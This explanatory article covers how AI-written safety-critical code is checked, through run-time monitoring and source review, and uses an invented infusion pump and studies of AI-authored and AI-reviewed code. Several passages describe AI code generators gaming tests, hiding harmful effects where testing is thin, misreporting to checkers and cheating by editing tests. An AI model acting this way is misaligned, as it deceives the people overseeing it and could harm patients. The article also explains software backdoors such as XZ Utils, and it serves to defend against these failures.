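# Checking AI-written software in safety-critical systems: run-time monitoring and source review

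## What has to be checked, and when a check can run

Software is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or do major damage. Such software moves the control surfaces of airliners, applies the brakes in cars, sets how fast infusion pumps deliver drugs, and shuts down chemical plants when pressure gets too high. Engineers and regulators judge it on several kinds of evidence. One of the oldest is source review, in which someone judges the code by reading it before it runs. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, lists manual code review among the traditional ways to check infusion pump software, with one team of engineers reading what another team wrote. A modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code.

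A language model or coding agent writes code much faster than a person can read it. In the Cambridge lecture *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) says that the volume of code then tends to grow sharply while reviewers' capacity stays the same, and reviewers begin to skim and to assume that the code is correct. The alternative is to check what a program does while it runs and to stop it before it does harm. Whether such checks can replace some of the reading depends on what they examine and when they run.

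### From source code to effects

Source code is the text that a programmer or an AI system writes. A compiler turns it into an executable, the machine instructions that a processor can execute. A run is one execution of those instructions, with particular inputs and timing, on a particular piece of hardware. Its trace is the sequence of states or events it produces. Effects are the operations by which a run changes something outside the program, such as a motor command, a disk write or a network message. A fact about the source does not settle everything about the executable, the run or its effects, and the reasons differ from step to step.

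The compiler translates source code into the machine code that runs. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005), in *WYSINWYX* (short for "What You See Is Not What You eXecute"), point out that analysis of the source, even a mathematical proof, can miss bugs that exist only in the machine code. Much embedded software is written in C, and Bagnara (2019), in *That's C, baby. C!*, argues that almost any piece of C text has no meaning until one knows the compiler, the libraries and the build settings, because the language definition leaves so much open.

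A compiler can remove a safety check that a reviewer sees in the source code. Suppose a programmer wants to stop a signed integer x from growing past the largest value the machine can store, and writes a test that halts the program if x + 100 is less than x. The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so an optimising compiler may treat overflow as impossible, which means the test can never succeed, and delete it. *CISB-Bench* (2026), a dataset of security bugs that compilers introduce, includes a case only if the compiler caused or materially enabled the failure, the program's behaviour or a requested protection changed as a result, and the change affects security. It puts cases where the source already contained undefined behaviour in a separate class, since some users will want to blame the programmer for those.

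A compiler can also be malicious. If its executable does not correspond to its supposed source, it can insert behaviour that appears in no source file. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) describes a way to check for this. A second, trusted compiler compiles the source of the suspect compiler's parent (the compiler that built it), and the resulting program then compiles the suspect compiler's source. If the output matches the suspect executable bit for bit, and some further assumptions hold, the executable corresponds to its source, a correspondence most reviewers take for granted.

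The next step is from executable to run. A program has an enormous number of possible runs, so one good run is weak evidence that the next will be good. Hardware can also make a run depart from every path the program allows. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 in cruise pitched down without being commanded to, with the autopilot still engaged, according to *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a paper from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports 22 minor injuries. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A single particle can flip a bit in memory or in the processor. Operators had to return to the previous software release.

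US investigators still had the case open when Daniels wrote, so the suspected cause remains unconfirmed. If the suspicion is correct, the corrupted value was never in the source for a reader to find, though a very good reader might have noticed that a protection was missing. Daniels, who worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, recalls that the team kept three copies of all critical data so that the program could detect and repair a flipped bit.

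The last step is from the program's internal states to its effects. Many internal mistakes have no effect outside the program, and a computation that looks normal can still end in a wrong command. A correct command can also fail to produce the correct result. For example, a pump motor can turn at the commanded speed while a clamp blocks the tube, and FDA's *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems* includes pumps that failed to sound an alarm in that situation.

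Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* that a proof concerns a description of the program, whereas what reaches the device depends on the run. For the proof to hold for the run, every new version must come with a machine-checkable proof, the hardware model must be complete and sound, the tools that lead from proof to executable must be trustworthy, and the bits that run must be the ones that were verified. If any of these conditions fails, there is no warning. Hu and colleagues concede that a system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would need no further guard.

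### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Whether software counts as safety-critical depends on the harm it could do. NASA's *SWE-205*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the label if hazard analysis shows that the software meets any one of five criteria:

- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition;
- it controls or mitigates such a condition;
- it controls safety-critical functions;
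- it limits the damage once a hazardous event occurs;
- it detects, reports and corrects a potentially hazardous state.

Most run-time checks meet the last criterion. A component meant to catch dangerous commands is itself safety-critical, so it must be checked too.

Standards assign software a criticality level based on the harm its failure could cause, and higher levels require more evidence. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) associates weak assurance with failure rates of about one in a thousand and strong assurance with about one in a billion. The latter is the maximum hourly rate allowed for catastrophic failures in airliners.

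They also distinguish three terms that are used interchangeably in everyday speech. A fault is a flaw, such as a design mistake. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault causes. A failure is a departure from the behaviour that people specified or expected of the system. Run-time checks mostly act after an error occurs but before it leads to a failure, and they tolerate the fault.

Recognising a failure requires a statement of what should have happened. A specification is a precise statement of what the software must and must not do. The part that covers one component is called that component's contract. It sets out what the component may assume about its inputs and surroundings, and what it must deliver when those assumptions hold.

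Software can meet its specification and still harm someone. The FDA gives the example of a pump that requires the patient's weight in kilograms but does not make the unit clear on its screen. If a nurse enters pounds, the software may compute the dose as specified and get it wrong by a factor of about 2.2. Comparing the code with the specification would not reveal this error. Khachaturov makes the same point about machine-checked proofs, which guarantee that the code matches the specification but not that the specification is correct.

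Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work into one validation task and three verification tasks. Validation checks whether the requirements, stated as changes in the world, would make the system safe in its real environment. Bloomfield and Rushby think the assumptions about that environment are often the most fault-prone part of the work. Verification of intent compares the specification with the requirements, and verification of correctness compares the implementation with the specification. Verification of innocuity means showing that any part of the implementation that does not come from a requirement, such as the unused parts of a software library, does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity deserves more attention when an AI system writes the code, because tests usually check for the behaviour people want and seldom for behaviour nobody thought of.

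### An honest generator or an adversarial one

The generator is the AI system that writes the code or proposes the action being checked. One can assume that it is honest but makes mistakes, or that it may be adversarial, in which case it may have designed the code to get past the check.

How much the evidence is worth depends on whether the code is assumed to contain honest mistakes or to be adversarial. Honest mistakes are not especially likely to fall where testing is thin, so a good sample of test runs gives some evidence about untested runs, but an adversary would put the harmful behaviour where testing is thin. Hu and colleagues assume an adversary and treat the generated code as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way. Such code may compute anything, hide a forbidden effect behind a branch that no test exercises, and misreport anything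 it tells the checker. The program's own logs and self-tests are therefore not evidence. Source review is also less reliable, because source can be deliberately written to look benign while it creates a vulnerability.

The argument for treating a coding tool as an adversary applies even if the manufacturer bought it from a reputable supplier and the model has no bad intentions. Hu and colleagues consider a compromised provider, poisoned training data, or prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. Khachaturov similarly advises human reviewers to treat the author as a potential adversary rather than a colleague. A guarantee that holds against an adversary also covers honest mistakes, but not the other way round. The drawback is that reviewers must discard evidence that would have been good if the generator were not adversarial.

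Regeneration makes the problem worse under either assumption. Hu and colleagues describe a growing practice in which people maintain the specification and treat the code as disposable. When the specification changes or a defect appears, the model regenerates the component. It may also regenerate it for each deployment to suit the local hardware and workload, which has made generated database engines about ten times faster. A wrong database answer does little lasting harm because one can discard it and run the query again, but a wrong dose of morphine cannot be taken back once it is given.

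Each regeneration produces a new program, but any review, test campaign, proof or record of years without accidents applies only to the old one. In the A320 case, one new release from an experienced supplier in a heavily regulated industry was apparently enough to make a flight computer vulnerable. If every hospital had its own version of a pump controller, somebody would have to gather the evidence again for each version, or base the safety argument on something that stays fixed when the code changes.

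### When the check runs, and what it asks

Hu and colleagues sort the available methods by two questions. Does the check run at admission, once, before the program may start, or does it run while the program is running, at each effect? And does it ask whether the effect is permitted, or whether it is correct, meaning that it is what the specification calls for in the present situation? Their table, with one example in each cell, looks like this:

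| | Is the effect permitted? | Is the effect correct? |
|---|---|---|
| At admission (repeated for every new version) | The eBPF verifier | Proofs in Verus |
| At run time (stays in place when the code changes) | seccomp | Run-time refinement |

The eBPF verifier, part of the Linux kernel, analyses small programs before the kernel loads them and rejects those it cannot show to be safe. Verus is a tool for proving that programs written in Rust meet their specifications. Seccomp is a Linux feature that restricts which requests a running program may make to the operating system. Run-time refinement is Hu and colleagues' own proposal, in which the generated code only proposes effects and a trusted mediator commits those that the specification would have produced.

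The columns differ in how much information the checker needs. A fixed list or limit is often enough to check permission. To check correctness, the checker must have the current request itself rather than rely on the program's report of it.

Checking a proof before a program is admitted covers every run that meets the proof's assumptions, and can reject a bad program before anyone depends on it. A run-time check covers only the current run, delays each effect, and may refuse a command when the patient needs some command to be given. But it examines the actual effect and does not have to be redone when the code changes.

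The table omits source review, which would belong in the upper row, and a reviewer can ask both questions. It also doesn't distinguish checks that can block an effect from those that only report it afterwards, as many monitors do. That difference matters a good deal in the lower row. The table comes from a position paper that argues for the lower right cell without an implementation or measurements, so it is useful for classifying methods but gives no evidence about which works best.

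### An invented infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers fluid or medication into a patient at a set rate. The pump in this example is invented, though its defects resemble faults in real devices. The clinician has ordered 5 mL/h, and the device limit is 20 mL/h. An AI-written controller sends the motor one command a second, so at the ordered rate each command delivers 5/3600 mL, or about 1.4 microlitres.

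A sensible contract would require the controller to send a command every second during an infusion, match each command to this patient's current order, keep every command within the device limit, and have no effects unrelated to the infusion. The controller breaks this contract in four ways.

Defect A appears after an occlusion alarm, the warning that the line is blocked. Once the nurse clears the alarm, the controller pumps 50 mL/h, and the patient receives an hour's dose in six minutes. Comparing the pumping rate with a single fixed number, the device limit, is enough to detect the defect. *Smiths Medical Recalls Medfusion 3500 and 4000 Syringe Pumps* describes the nearest real case, a 2020 recall of 46,395 devices. Those pumps could deliver too much or too little if someone interrupted a loading dose, primed the pump and restarted the infusion, in that order.

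With defect B, the controller mixes up two orders and pumps 8 mL/h. That is 60% too fast but well inside the limit, so a limit check permits every wrong command. A checker can detect the error only by comparing the commands with the order. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* for the BD Alaris system describes a similar problem, in which delayed and outdated programming requests could present a different rate or dose from that of the current infusion. In that case, a user still had to accept the wrong value before it took effect.

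Defect C causes the controller to stop sending commands after a rare key sequence, without raising an alarm. A check that examines each command can't catch this because there is no command to examine, so a monitor with a clock has to detect that the next command is late. FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction* describes a similar trigger in the Ivenix pump, which freezes if a user enters a rate with two leading zeros, such as 0010, that exceeds the drug library's limits, and then presses "Back" or "OK". Unlike the controller, the Ivenix pump sounds an alarm.

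With defect D, the controller sends patient records to an outside server. Its motor commands are all still correct, so no check on dosing, however strict, would find the defect. The records leave the hospital whether a developer forgot to remove a diagnostic feature or someone planted the code deliberately.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports a real equivalent in a bedside patient monitor. After an outside researcher supplied anomalous network traffic, the agency's team connected the monitor to a simulated network with a fake patient. On startup, the monitor began streaming the patient's data to a fixed address that belonged to a university. The team also found firmware code that fetched files from that address and overwrote the device's own. The manufacturer tried to fix the problem by removing a line that switched on the network connection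 at startup, but the backdoor code switched the connection on by itself.

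## How people review source code and how many defects they find

Someone who reads the pump controller's source code could, in principle, find all four defects before anyone connects a patient. A monitor can detect the 50 mL/h rate only after a nurse has cleared an occlusion alarm, whereas a reader can work out from the alarm-handling code what would happen. The reader can do the same for any other input that has not yet occurred and for dormant logic, such as a branch that runs only after a certain date.

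Reading the code can also reveal design decisions that nobody wrote down. For example, the controller might keep pumping at the last ordered rate when it loses its connection to the hospital's order system. That decision may be right or dangerous, but engineers who look only at records of normal infusions will not discover it. A reader can also judge whether another engineer could safely change the code later, which is hard to tell from a trace.

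### Formal inspection

Code review became a formal procedure at IBM in the 1970s. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a review team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator who runs the process and preferably comes from an unrelated project. Each member first studies the material alone, at about 125 lines an hour for systems software. The team then meets, and one member, usually the coder, explains the program aloud at about 150 lines an hour, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The team pursues each question only until it recognises an error, and looks for solutions later. Meetings last no more than two hours, because teams tend to find fewer errors after that.

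The moderator records each error's type and severity, notes whether something is missing, wrong or unnecessary, and writes a report within a day. The coder fixes every recorded error and the moderator checks the fixes. If the rework touches more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all the material again. Later teams use checklists and the records from earlier inspections to decide what to look for. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that checklists help with complex reviews but may make reviewers worse at simple ones.

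At these rates, a team of four spends almost 60 person-hours reviewing a thousand lines of code, before any rework. For a pump with 100,000 lines, the review would take about eight months with two full meetings every working day, and the team would have to start again if an AI system regenerated the code.

Fagan reports that inspections found 82% of the known errors in a business program and about two thirds of the errors reported during development in a systems programming project. Two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote the business program, which had 4,439 statements, in 1975, and three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing and preparation for the acceptance test found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found no more.

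Both figures probably overstate how well reading code finds defects. They combine inspections of the design with inspections of the code, and the totals include only errors that somebody found, so a defect that nobody triggered in six months of use is not counted.

*Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) reports data on 2,529 inspections from 81 NASA projects, covering requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. Inspections with the recommended number of participants found 14.0 defects on average, against 7.0 for the rest, but they took more effort and found fewer defects per hour of work. The 36 inspections that exceeded the two-hour limit found 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 for the others, though some of the long ones may have been several meetings recorded as one. Nobody knew how many defects the material contained, so detection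 rates cannot be calculated from these counts.

### Review of each change

Most organisations now use a lighter process, in which a colleague reads each proposed change before it joins the main body of code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes this process at Google. The author of a change checks the differences and the results of automatic analysis, then sends the change to a reviewer. The reviewer reads the differences without a meeting and attaches comments to particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and the reviewer approves it once they have settled all the comments. The review tool stores the discussion and the successive versions, but nobody lists the errors by type and severity, as the moderator does.

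In the logs of about 9 million changes at Google, the median change was 24 lines long and had one reviewer, and the whole review process took less than four hours. Most changes received no comment apart from the approval. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that Google had introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. Of 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said the comments had found a bug, although all 44 considered code review at Google valuable. Many of those changes presumably had no bug to find, and the interviews left out developers who deal with security and other specialist reviewers.

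*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied code review at Microsoft by observing and interviewing 17 developers, surveying 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classifying 570 review comments from 200 discussions. Of the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but only 14% of the comments concerned defects. Most of those were about small logic errors, such as an overlooked case, and only five concerned security. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as clearer names or the removal of unused code.

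Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the code. Programmers said that finding defects required a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and some reviewers admitted that they looked only for obvious bugs in unfamiliar code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which modules had more defects after release when a larger share of their reviewers lacked expertise in them.

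The 14% is the share of review comments that concern defects. Nobody knows how many defects the changes contained, so reviewers may have found nearly all of them or hardly any. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) uses findings of this kind to argue that coding agents should take over most reviewing, but that argument requires evidence about what human reviewers miss. The improvements also have some value for safety. Readable code matters a good deal if engineers will patch a pump's software for fifteen years, but less if a generator will replace it next month.

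### Experiments with known defects

Measuring a detection rate requires code whose defects the researchers already know. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. These were of three common types, which let an attacker run scripts in other users' browsers, send requests in a user's name, or insert commands into a database query. None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have found more because they were more willing to report a problem, rather than more skilled.

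Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 programs of at most 528 lines and recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Without AI help, the developers found a median of 50% of the issues. Conditions were favourable because the programs needed no specialist knowledge and the reviewers could run them. However, about 70% of the issues concerned matters such as structure and documentation, so 50% is only a rough guide to how many dangerous defects a reviewer would find.

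If a reviewer had a 50% chance of finding each of the pump's four defects, independently of the others, the chance of finding all four would be about 6%. With a second, equally good reviewer, it would rise to about 32% if the two missed defects independently, but they may well tend to miss the same ones. *SeRe* (2026), which presents a dataset of security reviews, cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which projects with thorough reviews had fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference.

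Some defects are harder for reviewers to see than others. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. They gathered the two groups separately, so the proportions don't show how often reviewers catch such defects. Reviewers were more likely to catch a vulnerability they could recognise from a few lines, such as a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed one if finding it meant running the code or understanding a large part of it, such as an error in how long a resource stays in use. The chance of catching a defect fell as the change touched more directories, and rose with the time the review took. Developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability, possibly because they also had more to review.

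In an experiment on code that failed to check its inputs properly, 60 of the participants who had missed the vulnerability still could not find it after researchers told them it was there.

### Reading speed and the size of a change

Reviewers who read faster generally find fewer errors per line. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects two sets of measurements from code inspections. In the first, inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines when they read 50 lines an hour, 1.2% at 150 and 0.6% at 200. In the second, they found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour and 0.8% at 750. The second group's rate at 150 lines an hour was about three times the first group's, so the error rate also depends a good deal on the code and the reviewers.

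Inspectors may also read clean code faster, which would link slower reading with more defects even if pace had no effect. A study of programmers reviewing their own work found that speed mattered even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, those programmers found more than half of the defects in their code. NASA inspections that kept to the recommended pace found about twice as many defects as the others before 1995 (15.6 against 7.4), but there was no significant difference afterwards (4.4 against 4.1). The Aetna inspectors, who found 82% of defects, the highest rate here, covered 539 statements an hour.

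Researchers often count a review as hasty if the reviewer approves more than 200 lines of code an hour, according to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). That seems a reasonable warning sign, but a slower review isn't necessarily a good one.

Reviews of smaller changes were more effective in two studies cited by *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023). The paper also reports that Google advises its developers that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 usually too large. The share of useful comments also falls as a change touches more files, according to research summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Working memory is probably one reason, since *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* cites evidence that it affects how well reviewers detect defects whose parts lie in different places in the code. Splitting a large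 change into small ones makes each easier to read, but it may also spread such a defect over several reviews, with nothing that looks wrong in any of them.

### When the harmful part is not in the source

Even a reviewer who misses nothing can judge only the code they read. In the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described an attacker who alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password that always works whenever it compiles the login program. A reviewer would find nothing wrong in the login program's source but would see the alteration in the compiler's source.

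The attacker therefore adds a second alteration, which makes the compiler detect when it is compiling its own source and insert both alterations into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the clean source. Compiling that source with the altered compiler then produces another altered compiler, even though the harmful code no longer appears in any source file. Reading the source cannot expose the attack, but double-compiling with a second, trusted compiler can.

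If reviewers read only some of the files that go into a program, an attacker can hide malicious code in the others without needing a malicious compiler. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and in early 2024 released two versions that contained a backdoor.

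The attacker hid the harmful machine code in the project's public repository, inside what looked like compressed test files, which reviewers cannot usefully read line by line. The script that extracted the code appeared only in the release archives, the packages from which Linux distributors build their software. When a distributor built the library on certain systems, the script unpacked the hidden code and linked it into the library. On some Linux distributions, the server program for remote logins loads that library, and the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's private key run commands on the machine.

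Reading the library's ordinary source code would not have revealed any of this, though comparing the release archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor through the behaviour of a running system. In March 2024 he noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before, and he traced the delay to the library. Most distributions had not yet put the affected versions into their stable releases, but the backdoor might have spread much further if it had run faster.

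### What a reader would have to notice in the pump

To find defect A, the overdose after an occlusion alarm, a reader has to work out which rate the motor receives once the nurse clears the alarm. If the code that handles the alarm sets the rate to 50 mL/h, anyone who knows that the limit is 20 mL/h can see the mistake in a few lines. If the code reuses a value that another part of the program stored while priming the line, the reader has to follow that value from file to file. The results of Paul and colleagues suggest that the mistake would be much easier to miss in the second case.

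Every line of code involved in Defect B, the mixed-up orders, might look correct. To find the defect, a reviewer has to know that hospitals can have two orders open at once and notice that the code never checks which one belongs to the current infusion. Reading the specification alongside the code would help if the specification mentions this case.

To find defect C, a reviewer has to work through sequences of key presses until one leads to a state in which the controller sends no commands, and then notice that no alarm follows. Because the fault is an omission, there may be no line of code that looks wrong. Fagan-style checklists include prompts for missing logic, and most of the logic errors in the Aetna program were omissions, so inspectors can find omissions if they look for them.

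Defect D, the leak of patient records, could be the easiest of the four to find. A reader needs no knowledge of dosing to wonder why a pump controller opens a connection to an unfamiliar server. If a developer forgot to remove a diagnostic feature, the connection is probably in plain view. An attacker could hide it by assembling the address from harmless-looking fragments, or by putting the code in a library or build script, where a reviewer who opened only the controller's own source files would not see it.

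## How review changes when AI systems write and review the code

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured as merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The engineers reached the target in the tenth month. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none.

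Some of that growth might have happened anyway. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

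### More changes, the same share reverted

Human review did not keep up. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the additional ones were larger, so the number of lines to read probably more than doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers checked more changes than people did, and the people who still reviewed code more often approved changes without comment.

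Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after merging. That counts in favour of AI-written code, but it doesn't mean the number of defects stayed the same. If a company makes twice as many changes and reverts the same share, it reverts twice as many. Reverts also reflect only mistakes somebody noticed. This company sells customer-support software, where users probably notice a broken feature fairly soon. Defect C in the invented pump, where a rare key sequence stops the motor commands, might go unnoticed for years, and until then the change that introduced it would count as a success.

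He and colleagues consider the company an unusually favourable case because it did not limit the use of AI tools. The gains were also concentrated in newer parts of the code and almost absent from older ones. Manufacturers who maintain the same device software for decades may therefore see a smaller increase in changes.

Direct comparisons of AI-written and human code have produced conflicting results. Research cited by He and colleagues found that AI-written code added technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) and that developers had to rework agents' code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no loss of maintainability when other developers later extended code written with AI help. Monperrus cites an early study in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot fairly often introduced known types of security weakness. Such results go out of date quickly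 because each study tests the models available at the time.

Any comparison also depends on knowing which programs are correct, and this is hard to establish. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, audited three widely used collections of short programs against the best available tests. Of the 424 programs that passed the audit, 79 later turned out to be defective.

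### Code written to pass its tests

A passed test is weaker evidence if the generator wrote the code to pass that particular test. Suppose engineers check the pump for defect A, the overdose after an occlusion alarm. They start an infusion at 5 mL/h, trigger the alarm, clear it, and check that the rate returns to 5 mL/h. A generator could pass this test by writing alarm code that always sets the rate to 5 mL/h. A patient whose order is for 2 mL/h would then receive the drug at two and a half times the ordered rate after every alarm. Reading the code would probably reveal the fixed number at once, as would a second test at a different rate.

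Agents can also cheat by changing the tests or by finding a solution they were not supposed to have. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the second method solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information it would not have in the realistic situation the exercise imitates. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug in a public project might look up the fix that the project later adopted. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines cheating as going outside the scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. Its researchers did not prompt any model to cheat.

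Both institutes used AI tools to search the records of what agents did, and both warn that the tools may have missed some cases, so their counts should be treated as minimums. They also studied test exercises, and cheating may be more or less common in code that companies deliver. A manufacturer can make cheating harder by hiding some tests from the generator.

Tests can check nothing even if nobody cheats. In one of the collections Farrag audited, the published test code defined its checks but never called them, so every function that loaded passed, including 252 defective ones. Once Farrag called the checks, none of the 252 passed.

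### How people react to code labelled as AI-written

Reviewers might read more carefully if they know that an AI system wrote the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 practitioners from 20 organisations review four Python files of about 77 lines each, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers took code written before ChatGPT and Copilot from open-source projects and added faults to it. In two of the four files, a header attributed one or two passages to an invented AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The same passages were labelled for only some participants, so the label alone could explain a difference in how people read them.

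Participants looked longer at labelled passages. They spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15 on a six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) more on a more complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved in steps of the same length, and Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that they read no more thoroughly. Many participants believed that they had read more thoroughly.

That may undervalue the extra time. Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which looking longer at faulty code was associated with finding more faults. They did not measure how many of the faults added to the code their own participants found, so it is unclear whether the label helped.

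In interviews, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to all the code. The other 12 had changed their criteria depending on their opinion of AI. Those who trusted it looked more at style and readability, and those who distrusted it looked more for logic errors. Fourteen participants used the prompt, and half of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against. A careless prompt could therefore lead to errors in the review as well as in the code.

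In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed participants four real vulnerabilities in Java programs and two possible patches for each. Two language models had written all the patches, and every patch passed the relevant tests. After participants chose the patch they thought was better, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one and an AI system the other, then let them change their choice.

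The results cover 79 Master's students and 14 professionals. Participants switched to the other patch in 32 of 186 cases (17.2%) when told that an AI system had written the one they chose, and in 12 of 186 (6.5%) when told that a person had. The whole difference came from the students, since the professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases in both conditions. With so few switches among the professionals, the experiment can't show that experience removes the bias.

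A false label led these participants to switch from one AI-written patch to another, so a bias against AI-written code may not be a useful safeguard. The professionals' reasons are perhaps more worrying, because they mentioned security less often than the students did and good coding practice more often. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took correctness for granted because they knew the patches had passed tests, which would be a mistake if the generator had cheated on the tests.

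In both experiments, people had only a few small pieces of code to read and no other work to do. In He and colleagues' study, reviewers with twice the usual load became more likely to approve code without comment. Any extra attention that reviewers give code because of its label probably shrinks as their queue grows.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer can keep up with an AI writer, so its usefulness depends on how good its reviews are. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) gave ChatGPT-4 Turbo, by now a very old model, 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised only 10% of the 447 points the human reviewers had raised. It also made many other comments, and about 40% of those the researchers checked were meaningful.

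Crupi and colleagues concluded that AI review should supplement human review. However, in the 29-developer experiment they cite, which produced the 50% detection rate for human reviewers, developers who started from an AI-generated review focused on the places it pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere.

Newer models do better, but a review can also make code worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's coding tool Codex) on 116 medium or hard programming-contest problems. One model wrote a draft program. A reviewer then read the problem and the draft, without running anything, and returned either the draft or a corrected version. Hidden tests checked whether the returned program solved the problem.

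| Writer | Solved without review | Solved after review by Claude | Solved after review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed Codex's programs, it repaired 26 failing ones and broke 5 working ones, while Codex's review of Claude's programs repaired 3 and broke 13. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with one that failed the tests. Claude was the stronger programmer, so the results fit the rule that a second model helps if it is better than the first. Xiang and colleagues tested only one pair of models, so they can't distinguish that explanation from others, and newer versions have since appeared.

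The experiment measures editing as much as reviewing, because every reviewer had to return a complete program. A reviewer that may only report problems can't break working code. For a pump controller, it would be sensible to separate reviewing from editing and to rerun all the tests after any edit.

Farrag measured the verdicts separately. Six small models from six vendors read short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement, and decided whether the program met it. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others also asked the model to explain any defect and propose a fix. The models accepted 1.0% of the defective programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones when asked only for a verdict. With the longer prompt, they accepted 0.8% of the defective programs and rejected 16.0% of the correct ones.

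Farrag examined the rejected programs more closely and found that many of the rejections that had seemed wrong were justified, because the programs had real defects that the tests had missed, often with very large numbers or other unusual inputs. With corrected labels, the explain-and-fix reviewers wrongly rejected 5.9% of correct programs. That figure may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for hidden defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected.

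The explanations and fixes were mostly useful. Other AI models judged that 99.5% of the explanations for correct rejections identified the planted defect. Of the proposed fixes, 93.1% passed the tests, or 85.1% on the two most demanding sets of tests. But trying to fix a program that was already correct can break it. Among fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the closer examination, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run.

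### What the rates would mean for 1,000 changes

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective. At Farrag's rates, an explain-and-fix reviewer would accept about one of the defective changes, while a human reviewer who finds half of all defects would accept 50.

The AI reviewer would also reject 144 (16%) of the 900 correct changes, bringing the total to 243 rejections, about 59% of them wrong. With the corrected labels, it would reject 53 correct changes, and about 35% of its 152 rejections would be wrong. Someone who read only the rejected changes would read about 15% to 24% of all the changes, but would have to trust the reviewer about the rest.

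The balance depends heavily on how common defects are. If only one change in 1,000 were defective, the reviewer would reject about 59 correct changes along with the defective one, even at the corrected rate. People who have seen dozens of mistaken objections in a row may well dismiss the valid one and approve the defective change.

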